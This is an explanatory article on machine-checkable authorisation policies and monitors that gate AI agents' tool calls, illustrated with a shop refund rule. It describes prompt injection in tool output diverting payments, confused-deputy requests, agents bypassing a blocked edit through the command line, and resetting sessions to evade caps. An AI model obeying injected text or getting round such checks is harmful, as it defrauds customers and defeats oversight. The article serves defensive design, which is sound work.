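# Machine-checkable authorisation rules for AI agents, enforced at API, data and system-command interfaces

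## What an authorised action is and who checks it

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions, together with the software that carries them out. Companies connect agents to order databases, payment services, mailboxes and command lines. This raises the problem of deciding which program may do what, to which data and on whose behalf, which computer security researchers have worked on since the 1960s. One approach is to write the permissions as precise rules, called the policy, and have ordinary software, called the monitor, check each action against them before it takes effect. The model takes no part in the check, so the outcome does not depend on its training or on what someone has typed to it.

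*$\tau$-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), for example, tests customer-service agents in a simulated online shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and functions for cancelling, exchanging and returning goods. One customer, Mei Davis, has an order, #W2890441, that includes a water bottle priced at $54.04. Suppose somebody else logs in under their own account, quotes that order number and asks for a refund. In the successor benchmark, *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025), the agent's prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation) says that the agent "must deny any requests for tasks related to any other user". Whether the refund goes through then depends on the model's output, and a plausible story about a shared household might be enough to get an exception.

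*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) enforces the benchmark's rules with a program that sits between the agent and the shop's functions. When the agent proposes a call on an order, the program looks up the order in the shop's database and compares its owner with the customer who logged in. If the two differ, the call does not run. The ownership check does not use the conversation, so the story about the household cannot affect the result.

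The experiment ran five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, small by current standards, on retail, airline and telecom tasks, with and without the monitor. Without it, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database; with it, they executed none. Across the two versions of the experiment that used the monitor, it stopped 1,702 calls, 268 of which concerned an order or other resource that the customer did not own. Agents often retried a refused call, so 268 is not a count of wrongful refunds prevented. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% without the monitor to 68.9% when the agent learned only that its call had not run. When the monitor also returned the broken rule and a hint, agents completed 70.9% of tasks, and the difference from the agents without a monitor could be due to chance.

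Putting a monitor in front of the tools does not make the model itself harder to fool. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested 15 models in eight attack scenarios. The models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, but with a monitor in place, no attack succeeded against any of them. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a live contest with a $5,000 bounty in which attackers fooled the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that result is still consistent with a true success rate of about one in 300. The result also covers only actions. An attack that does harm through the wording of a reply, such as bad medical advice, never reaches the monitor.

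### From model output to action

A language model outputs text, so other software must carry out actions such as refunds. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name and a schema describing the arguments it accepts. When the model selects a tool, its output contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run that tool. The example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* contains the tool's name, an identifier for the request and the arguments. For the water bottle, the name would be `return_delivered_order_items`, and the arguments would be the order number, the item number and a payment method. The developer's application reads the request, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which then issues another call or finishes with a reply.

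*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) has its monitor check a call after the agent requests it and before it runs. The monitor needs a specific call to judge, because an agent's access to a refund tool doesn't show which order it will name, and it must judge that call before the money is sent. It must also make sure that what runs is what it checked. It therefore forwards only the arguments it has examined, and it ties a user's confirmation to a digest (a short fingerprint) of the complete call, so that changing any argument voids the confirmation.

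Some tools do not let the developer check an action before it runs. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the application receives the response, too late for a monitor inside the application to block it. The developer can decline to enable these tools or rely on whatever checks the server's operator applies.

### Identity and permission

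A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority an action uses. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined it as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so the unit of accountability. The action is the operation requested, and the resource is the thing it operates on. In the retail case, the principal is the logged-in customer, the action is the return and the resource is order #W2890441. The policy defines which combinations of these are acceptable and under what conditions.

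If these terms are badly chosen, a rule can permit actions it should block. An example rule in the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, lets a principal with the username "refund-agent" use a refund tool when the amount is below $500. The resource in that rule is the gateway, the server through which tool calls pass, so the rule limits the size of a refund but has no term for the customer or the owner of the order. A monitor could apply the rule correctly and still let a stranger collect Mei Davis's $54.04 refund.

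Any such decision involves two checks. Authentication establishes who is asking, typically by a password or a login token. Authorisation determines whether that party may have this particular action done. The stranger passes authentication, since the account is real and the password is correct, but fails authorisation. Knowing the order number doesn't help with either check. In one run of *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), where coding agents build customer-service agents, the code for the retail tools includes ownership checks and a comment that an order number "is not an identity credential".

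The source of the monitor's facts also matters. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a discount rule that uses two sources. The customer's membership tier comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. The monitor can rely on the tier but must treat the quantity as a proposal. If the customer's identity also came from an argument written by the model, an ownership check would compare the database with whatever name the model supplied, and a stranger could pass the check by persuading the model to supply another customer's name.

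Common software for building agents leaves the second check to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks the argument values in each call against a policy and blocks calls that fail. Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The default code made the change on a mock payment system, while a monitor with a list of verified accounts blocked the identical call. Developers can add such a monitor to these frameworks themselves.

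### Requirements on the monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set the standard for judging monitors. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though any of them might run a hostile program on it. The report proposed confining every program to the data and other programs that its user had authority to reach. Anderson called the mechanism for this a reference monitor and required that it be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Later accounts often split the second requirement in two, so that the monitor must run on every access and must be impossible to bypass.

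Anderson showed how an existing system, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, failed. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, most of which ran with the register's check suspended. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

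Saltzer and Schroeder turned the second requirement into the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, this means the monitor checks every action with an outside effect before it happens. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier decision, because the person's authority may have changed since then. Two of their other principles, default deny and least privilege, recur throughout work on agents. Default deny, which they called "fail-safe defaults", means the monitor blocks whatever no rule allows. A legitimate user blocked by a missing rule will complain, whereas a missing prohibition in a system that allows actions by default could go unnoticed for years. Least privilege means giving each program and user only the authority the job needs, so an agent that handles returns should not have a tool that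 changes the shop's payout account.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ring-0 by Default* that rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's criteria. Nothing forces the model's output to follow a rule in its prompt, text from customers and documents enters the same model and can override the rule, and nobody can test every conversation.

Real software checks can also fail if they are in the wrong place. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that the access checks were inside individual tools. When the file-editing tool blocked a write, the agent could still write the file through the command line. An ownership check inside the refund function has the same weakness if the agent can reach the payment service by another path. AWS argues that checks scattered through many tools are hard to audit, and recommends a single checkpoint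 outside both the agent and the tools. AWS sells such a checkpoint, but its argument is close to Anderson's third requirement, and the command-line result supports it.

Even a monitor that meets every requirement relies on things it does not control. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the refund rule, it includes the login system, the order database, the code that carries approved calls to the payment service, and the rule itself. *Agenra* (2026) describes a compromised directory that returns a false address, so that the monitor, correctly following its rule, approves a message to it. A monitor also cannot enforce a requirement that its policy omits. Sankar and colleagues say their guarantee holds if the monitor's information about the shop is accurate and every consequential call passes through the monitor. The main attraction of the whole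 approach is that the language model is not in the trusted base for the ownership rule. Engineers have to vouch for a database lookup and a few lines of policy, which is much easier than vouching for the model.

### Whose authority an agent uses

Anderson's scheme confines a program to the authority of the user it runs for, so the system must know who that user is. With agents this is often unclear. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that four parties may be distinct: the user who requested the task, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. In a shop, for example, the customer makes a request, the model chooses the call, the company's server holds the key to the payment account, and an outside payment service checks that the key is valid and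 pays. The payment service has correctly authenticated the company but cannot tell whose order led to the request.

An agent may delegate part of a task to a sub-agent, and Li and colleagues found that such sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, a sub-agent that only summarises a document should not be able to change it.

Security researchers have a name for what can follow. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article, tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory, which also held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One of them named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) puts the general case formally. Let $(o,r)$ be the right $r$ over an object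 $o$, $U$ the user and $D$ the deputy, which is the program acting on the user's request. A confused deputy occurs when

$$(o,r)\notin \mathrm{Priv}(U), \qquad (o,r)\in \mathrm{Priv}(D),$$

and $D$ exercises $(o,r)$ as a consequence of a request from $U$.

The operating system checked the compiler's access, and the check succeeded because the compiler was entitled to write to the billing file, as UT Austin's lecture slides *Confused Deputy* explain. The compiler held authority from both the user and the administrator, and the system did not check which authority it was using for this write. Complete mediation, which means checking every access, is therefore not enough if the monitor tests the wrong principal's rights. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes the same problem in agents. In its example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an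 agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access for administrative work, so a check on the agent's own permissions would let the query through.

Prompt injection fits the same pattern. An attacker places text in an email, web page or document that an agent will read, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The attacker has no rights over the user's account, but the agent has many, and the text serves as the request. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes this view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology does not distinguish instructions from data. (SQL injection is an older attack in which a database treats input to a query as a command.) Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's advice to reduce "the risk and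 the impact" instead of hoping for a fix.

Injection is also harder to catch than the stranger with the order number. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, a customer is exchanging goods from their own order when an instruction hidden in a tool's output leads the agent to bill the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The call passes the ownership check because the order is the customer's, and it would go through if that were the shop's only rule. The monitor blocks it under two other rules, because the customer had not confirmed the exchange and the gift card was not on the account.

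Using software to enforce the instruction to leave other people's orders alone raises three questions. How does someone write the instruction as a condition that a program can evaluate? Where between the model and the payment service should the program evaluate it? What does a passed check guarantee about what the agent has done?

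## Turning an authorisation policy into a property a machine can check

A program cannot evaluate the instruction "only authorised actions are allowed" until someone decides which actions it covers, where authority comes from and which facts to consult. Translating a policy into a form a program can check can lose some of its details. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes a policy that allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system turns this policy into a credential for sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Both steps work as designed, but the agent can still send a different document to a stranger.

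Suppose a shop lets an agent pay refunds. The agent may refund only orders that belong to the customer it is serving, only after that customer has passed an identity check, and only up to $500 a day in total. Even this fairly careful wording is ambiguous. If "a day" means a calendar day, the agent could pay $500 at ten to midnight and another $500 twenty minutes later. A limit over any 24-hour period would prevent this. "In total" could mean per customer, per agent or for the whole shop. In this example, the limit covers all refunds the agent pays in a calendar day, across all customers.

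### The general form

A common way to make authority explicit is to record it in grants. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines a task grant as part of the user's authority, delegated to an agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. A grant differs from tool availability, which determines what the agent can call, and from an approval, which is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation. Authority for one step does not carry over to the next, so an agent with permission to read a document may still lack permission to send it.

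Let the trace $e_1,\dots,e_n$ be the ordered record of the actions that ran. Write $G$ for the set of grants, $h_i$ for the history before action $e_i$, and $D_i$ for the facts that hold at that moment, such as who owns which order. The property is then

$$\forall i\le n\;\;\exists g\in G:\quad \mathrm{covers}(g,e_i)\;\wedge\;\mathrm{valid}(g,e_i,h_i,D_i).$$

Every action that runs must fall under some grant, and that grant must be valid when the action runs. The first condition, $\mathrm{covers}$, compares the principal, action and resource with the terms of the grant. The second, $\mathrm{valid}$, tests everything that can change, such as an expiry date or a remaining budget.

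The timing matters because an agent may plan a refund while its grant is valid but send the request after the grant has expired or another refund has used up the budget. *TraceGrant* (2026) makes the budget part of the authority. Each proposed action needs evidence for its important arguments and enough remaining budget, which the action then consumes. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) goes further and authorises only one exact action with all its arguments filled in, so permission to refund $50 does not allow a refund of $500.

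The general form is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows up at some finite point in the run. Here that point is the first action without a valid grant, and a monitor can block the action just before it happens. A monitor that blocks everything also satisfies the property, so the shop has to check separately that honest customers can get their money back. Not every useful requirement is a safety property, and theorems discussed later show which requirements a monitor can enforce.

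### From hazards to rules

The formula does not specify which conditions a grant should contain. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) derive them in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers use for aircraft and autonomous vehicles. The designer lists everyone the system affects and what each of them values, and turns each value into a possible loss. The designer then finds the behaviour that could cause each loss, decides which losses are serious enough to prevent, and writes requirements to prevent them.

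The example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague, giving the appointment as the reason. There is no attacker, and each tool works correctly. The analysis produces two requirements. Notification emails must leave out private information unless the user explicitly allows it, and the agent must promptly tell all attendees about a change.

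A program still cannot check either requirement, because "private" and "promptly" have no definition yet. Doshi and colleagues therefore treat all event details as private from people who are not attending the event, and anything derived from private data as at least as private. An email must then exclude data that is private from its recipient. They replace "promptly" with a rule that each calendar update must be "directly followed by" one email to each attendee. If each email is a separate call, only one can come directly after the update, so a checker that applied this wording strictly would reject every meeting with two or more attendees. Writing a formal rule often exposes such ambiguities, and someone who knows the purpose of the requirement has to resolve them.

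In the example shop, the same analysis explains why the refund rule has three parts. The ownership condition is there because a customer loses money if the refund for their order goes to someone else. The identity check is there because a thief may have the customer's password. The daily cap limits the damage if the other two parts fail.

The next step is to define a vocabulary. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of predicates (statements with blanks to fill in), each with a fixed number of arguments and an intended meaning. The shop needs an action $\mathrm{Refund}(o,x)$, for a refund of $x$ dollars on order $o$, and facts about ownership, identity and earlier payments. The vocabulary must also cover every way money can leave the shop. If cancelling an order or exchanging an item can also return money, a cap on the refund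 tool alone doesn't limit those payments. Wei and Xiong therefore argue that authority should refer to effects, such as money spent or data disclosed, not to tool names.

Each fact then needs a source. The customer's identity can come from the login system, the order's owner from the order database, the result of the check from the identity service and the amount already paid from the payment ledger. The model proposes only the order number and the refund amount. Facts about the content of data are harder to obtain. Doshi and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, makes descriptive labels on tools optional. They propose that every tool server provide labels for what the tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. These labels help only if they are correct. A company can probably trust the labels on its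 own tools, but for tools from an open market, Doshi and colleagues suggest relying on trusted vendors or certification.

*Before the Tool Call* extends default deny to broken inputs, so the monitor must refuse if the agent's credential has expired or the policy is unavailable. But a policy author can still undo this protection through the wording of a condition. Suppose the shop keeps a list of customers under investigation for fraud, and the service that holds the list fails. A rule that blocks customers on the list now blocks nobody, while a rule that requires a positive "cleared" result blocks everyone. The second rule is safer, though customers will complain until the service recovers.

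Finally, the author tests the rule on cases with known answers. For the shop, these should include a refund on the customer's own order before the identity check, a refund on somebody else's order after it, and totals of exactly $500 and one cent more. They should also include a negative amount, because a "refund" of minus $400 would reduce the running total and make room for another $400. Doshi and colleagues also modelled their calendar agent in Alloy, a tool that searches all runs up to a chosen size but no longer ones. Alloy quickly found runs that leaked private data without the rules, but found none once the rules were added, and harmless rescheduling was still possible.

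### The refund rule written out

Let $e_i=\mathrm{Refund}(o,x)$ be the proposed action and $c$ the customer the agent is serving. The three clauses are

$$\mathrm{owner}(o)=c,$$

$$\exists j<i:\; e_j=\mathrm{Verified}(c),$$

$$x>0\quad\text{and}\quad x+\sum_{j\in R_i}x_j\le 500.$$

Here $\mathrm{Verified}(c)$ means that $c$ has passed an identity check in the same conversation, and $R_i$ is the set of refunds the monitor has already approved that day. The grant is valid for this refund only if all three clauses are true.

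Suppose the customer owns the orders and has passed the identity check. The agent requests refunds of $200, $250, $100 and $50, in that order.

| Refund requested | Approved earlier that day | Total if approved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | $200 | allow |
| $250 | $200 | $450 | allow |
| $100 | $450 | $550 | block |
| $50 | $450 | $500 | allow |

The blocked $100 refund doesn't count toward the total, so the monitor still allows the $50 refund, which brings the total to exactly $500. The monitor then blocks every refund until midnight. A rule that only limited each refund to $500 would have allowed all four.

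### Four kinds of condition

The clauses require different amounts of memory. Ownership is a condition on a single request, so the monitor can check it using only the call and the current database, with no record of earlier events. The identity check is a condition on history. The monitor must record whether a particular event has occurred, but one yes-or-no entry per customer is enough. The cap is a condition on a running total, which the monitor must store and update with each approved refund.

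Which category a clause falls into depends partly on where the shop stores its information. If the identity service writes "verified" into the customer's login session, the monitor can read that field and treat the second clause as a condition on a single request. The identity service then tracks the history instead of the monitor, so it becomes part of the trusted base.

Now suppose the shop adds that the agent may refund an order "only if the complaint is reasonable". This condition is a semantic predicate, meaning that its truth depends on interpretation. The order database doesn't record whether a complaint is reasonable, so a person or another model has to judge it. The rule can then use the verdict as a fact, $\mathrm{Reasonable}(o)$. The monitor can guarantee that no refund goes through without a favourable verdict, but not that the verdict is right. If the judge is a language model,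 a customer might persuade it to accept an unreasonable complaint, just as they might persuade the agent.

Existing systems allow such mixtures. One sample rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a money transfer only if the running total stays below 60,000, a content filter finds no account numbers in the request's text, and the caller is not in a blocked group. Palumbo and colleagues let rule authors call classifiers from inside a policy. Putting the conditions in one rule is convenient, but it doesn't make the filter or the classifier more accurate.

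The shop could instead replace the vague condition with one that a program can decide exactly. In a sample rule from AWS, the monitor blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order. That changes the policy, because it refuses a reasonable complaint on day 91 and does nothing to stop an absurd one on day 5. Alternatively, the monitor could ask a person only in doubtful cases. Doshi and colleagues would let data that may be personal carry a label such as "unsure", which would make the monitor ask the user for confirmation. For refunds, I expect most shops would want exact conditions for ownership and money, and a human decision where the complaint itself is in dispute.

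### Cedar

Cedar is a policy language that AWS developed and released as open source. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe its rules as having an effect, which is either "permit" or "forbid", a scope that limits the principal, action and resource, and optional further conditions. The refund rule could look like this, with the customer as the principal and the order as the resource:

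```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when {
  resource.owner == principal &&
  context.verified &&
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.paidToday + context.amount <= 500
};
```

Cedar allows a request $q$ if at least one permit rule is true of it and no forbid rule is:

$$\mathrm{Allow}(q)\iff (\exists p\in P:\;p(q)=\mathrm{true})\;\wedge\;\neg(\exists f\in F:\;f(q)=\mathrm{true}),$$

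where $P$ is the set of permit rules and $F$ the set of forbid rules. With no rules at all, the answer is therefore no. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a single matching forbid rule outweighs any number of permits. The shop could add a forbid rule for orders more than 90 days old and be sure that no later permit would override it.

But errors complicate the choice between the two kinds of rule. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a rule that produces an error during evaluation. If the fact `paidToday` is missing, Cedar ignores the permit rule above and denies the refund, because nothing else permits it. If the order's age is missing instead, Cedar ignores the forbid rule for old orders, and the permit rule can allow the refund. Cedar's validator is designed to prevent most such errors. The developer writes a schema that lists the types of principals, actions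 and resources and the attributes each must have, and the validator rejects rules that could read something absent. This protection depends on the shop's software supplying data that matches the schema.

Cedar keeps no state between requests and has no loops. In the refund rule, other software computes `verified` and `paidToday` and passes them in with each request. Cedar can check that 450 plus 100 exceeds 500, but it cannot check whether the 450 is correct.

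### Datalog

Datalog began as a language for querying databases. A Datalog program consists of facts and rules, and each rule derives a new fact when everything on its right-hand side is true. Its rules can be recursive, meaning that a predicate can appear in its own definition. This suits chains of delegation. Suppose a customer asks an agent for a refund, and the agent passes the job to a sub-agent:

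```
ActsFor(p, c) :- Delegated(c, p).
ActsFor(p, c) :- Delegated(q, p), ActsFor(q, c).
Allow(a) :- Refund(a, p, o), Owner(o, c),
            ActsFor(p, c), Verified(c).
```

In the first line, program `p` acts for customer `c` if the customer delegated to it directly. The second line extends this to delegation through any number of intermediate steps. The last line allows action `a`, in which `p` requests a refund of order `o`, if `p` acts for the order's owner and the owner has passed the identity check. Cedar can follow membership through nested groups that the application supplies, but a Cedar author cannot define a new recursive relation such as "acts for".

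Palumbo and colleagues built their monitor, FORGE, around such rules. They use recursion mainly to trace influence. For example, an email that depends on a message that depends on a file inherits the file's sensitivity, and the same holds for longer chains. FORGE blocks an action whenever a rule derives "deny", even if another derives "allow". When the rules derive neither, FORGE applies a default that the deployer chooses. The deployer must therefore set it to deny, which Cedar does automatically.

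Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. This is safe in the rule above, because a missing owner or identity check means no permission. It is unsafe for the fraud list in the earlier example, because a missing fact there removes a reason to deny. Plain Datalog also cannot add up a list of payments, so the refund cap needs either an extension to the language or a total supplied from outside, as in Cedar.

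### Temporal logic and automata

Temporal logic adds operators for the order of events. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a version for finite traces, with operators that include $\mathsf{G}$ for "always", $\mathsf{F}$ for "eventually" and $\mathsf{U}$ for "until". Let $R$ stand for a refund and $V$ for a successful identity check on the served customer. The second clause of the refund rule becomes

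$$(\neg R\;\mathsf{U}\;V)\;\vee\;\mathsf{G}\,\neg R.$$

There is no refund until an identity check succeeds, or there is no refund at all. The second condition is needed because $\mathsf{U}$ requires the check to succeed eventually, and many customers only want to know when a parcel will arrive, so they may never go through one.

Xiao and colleagues compile each formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. For this formula, the automaton starts in an "unverified" state and moves to "verified" when a check succeeds. A refund in the unverified state leads to an error state, and the monitor blocks any action that would take the automaton there. The same automaton can check a recorded run afterwards. If the agent verifies one customer and then serves another, an automaton with a single "verified" state would allow the second customer's refund. The predicates must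 therefore compare the name on the check with the name on the refund, and Xiao and colleagues include a predicate for such comparisons.

Temporal logic can also require future actions. "Every refund must eventually lead to a receipt" is $\mathsf{G}(R\to\mathsf{F}\,S)$, where $S$ means that the agent sends a receipt. Just after a refund, the rule is neither satisfied nor broken, because the receipt may still come. The checker waits and reports a failure if the session ends without a receipt. Xiao and colleagues note that FORGE's rules can require something to have happened already but cannot require a follow-up. A monitor that only blocks actions cannot force the agent to send the receipt, but it can record the failure.

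The basic logic handles running totals poorly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, observes that past-time temporal logic over true-or-false statements cannot aggregate numbers. One remedy is to encode every possible total as a state. The $500 cap then needs 501 states if refunds are in whole dollars and 50,001 if they are in cents, which is feasible but clumsy. Xiao and colleagues instead keep a counter next to the automaton and tell the formula only whether the total is within the limit.

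AWS took a different route with Dogwood, a language that adds history to Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes operators for whether an event happened within a time window, how often it happened, and what its amounts add up to. The operators are based on metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to time limits and to data values such as account numbers. A sample rule from AWS forbids a transfer if the total over five minutes, including the current request, is at least 3,000, so it blocks the third transfer of 1,000 in that period. Changing the number to 500 would not quite implement the shop's "up to $500" policy, because the rule would block the final $50 refund, which brings the total to exactly 500. The rule must instead forbid totals greater than 500.

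Dogwood also can't reliably enforce a daily limit. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, its time windows extend back at most 24 hours and cover only the current session. The calling software chooses the session's identifier, so it can start a new session and reset the total to zero. AWS warns that such limits can guide a cooperative caller but don't protect against a determined one. To enforce a true daily cap, the shop needs a ledger that covers all sessions. Wei and Xiong describe a similar problem when work is split between agents. If two agents are each allowed one purchase, they can make two in total.

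### The price of expressiveness

A language that can say more is generally harder to analyse. Cutler and colleagues kept Cedar small so that software can answer questions about all possible requests, not just the ones a tester thinks of. Their compiler translates rules into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To compare two versions of a policy, the solver looks for a request that one version allows and the other denies. It either finds one or shows that none exists, and on the example policies this took 75.1 milliseconds on average. (The proofs behind this method are a separate subject.)

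The analysis can catch mistakes that look harmless. In an example from AWS, a shop permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An administrator adds a second condition to the exception, so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows the discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule denied, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter. Cedar's analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive. It also finds rules that contradict each other. In another AWS example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Because forbid rules override permit rules, no gold customer could get a refund.

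Checking one action against a Datalog policy always finishes, in time that grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. But Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that analysis of a whole policy is not always complete when its rules are recursive, so a tool may fail to determine whether two policies are equivalent. According to InfoQ, Cedar's automated analysis does not work at all on Dogwood rules with temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A shop can keep its ordinary Cedar rules unchanged in Dogwood, but once it adds the cap as a temporal condition, it can no longer run the automated comparison between its old and new policies.

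The effect on speed is less clear-cut. On three example applications, Cutler and colleagues found that Cedar decided requests 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego, a general policy language based on Datalog. Most of them worked at AWS, and their test compared particular programs as well as languages. FORGE's Datalog checks had a median time below one millisecond in customer-service tests, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model can take to respond. An automaton needs only one step per action, however long the run, but in the worst case it can be far larger than the formula it came from. In Dogwood, checks can take longer as the log of past events grows. AWS limits each policy to three temporal operators and each policy engine to 25 temporal policies.

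One compromise for the refund rule is to keep the rule in Cedar and let the payment ledger supply the day's total. The shop can then analyse the rule for every possible value of `paidToday`. The analysis does not cover the code that computes this value, which is hard to get right when requests arrive together. InfoQ repeats an AWS example in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive at once under a $5,000 cap. A monitor that adds up completed transfers gets a total of zero each time and allows all three, while one that adds up requests blocks the third. If the shop counted only completed refunds, simultaneous requests for $200, $250 and $100 would all be allowed in the same way, costing it $550.

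Wei and Xiong's remedy is an atomic reservation. The monitor checks the total and reserves the money in one indivisible step, so no other request can read the old total in between. If a payment fails and the payment service confirms that nothing was paid, the shop can safely release the reserved money. If the connection drops and the outcome is unknown, the shop must choose between releasing the money, which risks exceeding the cap, and holding it, which may deny a refund to a customer who is entitled to one.

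## Where the check can sit: tool calls, data and system commands

When Mei Davis returns her $54.04 water bottle, the refund begins as a tool call. The shop's software then records it by changing a row in the database, and a process on the shop's server sends a message to the payment service over an encrypted network connection. A monitor could stop the refund at any of these three points, but it would have different information at each.

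A monitor that receives the tool call has the operation's name, its arguments and the login session. If it can also query the order database and the payment ledger, it can evaluate the whole refund rule, including the daily cap. It cannot check whether the code behind the tool does anything besides paying the refund.

A monitor at the database can read which account is making the change and the row's old and new values. It can still check who owns the order and add up the day's refunds. But it has no record of the conversation, so it can't distinguish a refund that Mei requested from one triggered by an injected instruction.

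At the network connection, the operating system can identify the process, the destination and the quantity of data, but encryption hides the order number and the amount. A check there can therefore decide only whether this process may contact the payment service.

Surapani and colleagues find that, across six possible positions, a monitor closer to the model has access to more information about the task, while one closer to the resource is harder to bypass. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "semantic gap" for the mismatch between a policy's terms and the events at the point of enforcement. For example, an operating system can restrict which files a browser writes, but only the browser can control which website receives which cookie.

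*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives a condition for a policy to survive the move from one interface to another. Let $P$ be the approved policy, $M(P)$ the controls that implement it and $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ the effects those controls let through. The function $\alpha$ translates those effects into the policy's vocabulary. The controls preserve the policy if

$$\alpha\bigl(\mathcal{E}(M(P))\bigr)\subseteq \mathrm{Permitted}(P).$$

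If the shop's only control is a network rule that lets the agent's process reach the payment service, the agent can make any payment the service would accept, including sending Mei's $54.04 to a stranger, so the condition fails. If the rule instead lets only a gateway that checks every refund reach the service, the condition can hold. The network rule is still crude, but it stops the agent from bypassing the detailed check.

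### Checks on the tool call

A gateway receives each tool call, checks the form of its arguments, looks up the facts the policy needs, and forwards or refuses the call. Checking the form does little by itself, because a stranger's order number is as well formed as Mei's. An ordinary API gateway is not enough either. Errico (2026) points out in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* that such gateways enforce identity and rate limits but cannot determine whether an action makes sense given what the agent has already read.

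The gateway also needs to get its facts from sources that the model cannot alter. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, built a monitor that takes the user's identity from the authenticated session and the type of action from the tool's manifest, a file that declares what the tool does. It takes the resource from typed arguments that match registered identifiers. The monitor does not accept the model's own account of its action, its authority or the earlier step it is continuing. If it cannot establish a required fact from an accepted source, it blocks the call. In a test with file tools, 99% of the checks took less than a millisecond.

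The manifest is a weak point because the tool may do something the manifest leaves out. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. It proposes "effect contracts" that list the data each operation can read, whom it can send data to and what it can change. The monitor will miss any effect a contract omits, and it will block useful work if the contract lists effects the tool cannot produce.

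An agent can misread even an honest description. In an example from *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), an agent reads "clean up old records" as permission for bulk deletion and calls `delete_records` with a wildcard, which matches every record. A gateway could refuse wildcards in that argument. The paper itself proposes sorting calls by whether they can be reversed or compensated for, and requiring higher authorisation for the irreversible ones.

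Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers only actions that pass through their monitor. The gateway therefore depends on other controls to block routes around it, and one of the most important is limiting who holds the credentials.

### Authority carried in credentials

The payment service belongs to another company and has no access to the shop's conversation with Mei. It uses a credential sent with the request to decide whether to pay. The simplest kind is an API key, a secret string that gives any holder the same access. Surapani and colleagues note that the service cannot tell the intended agent from an attacker who has stolen the key, or from the same agent acting on an injected instruction.

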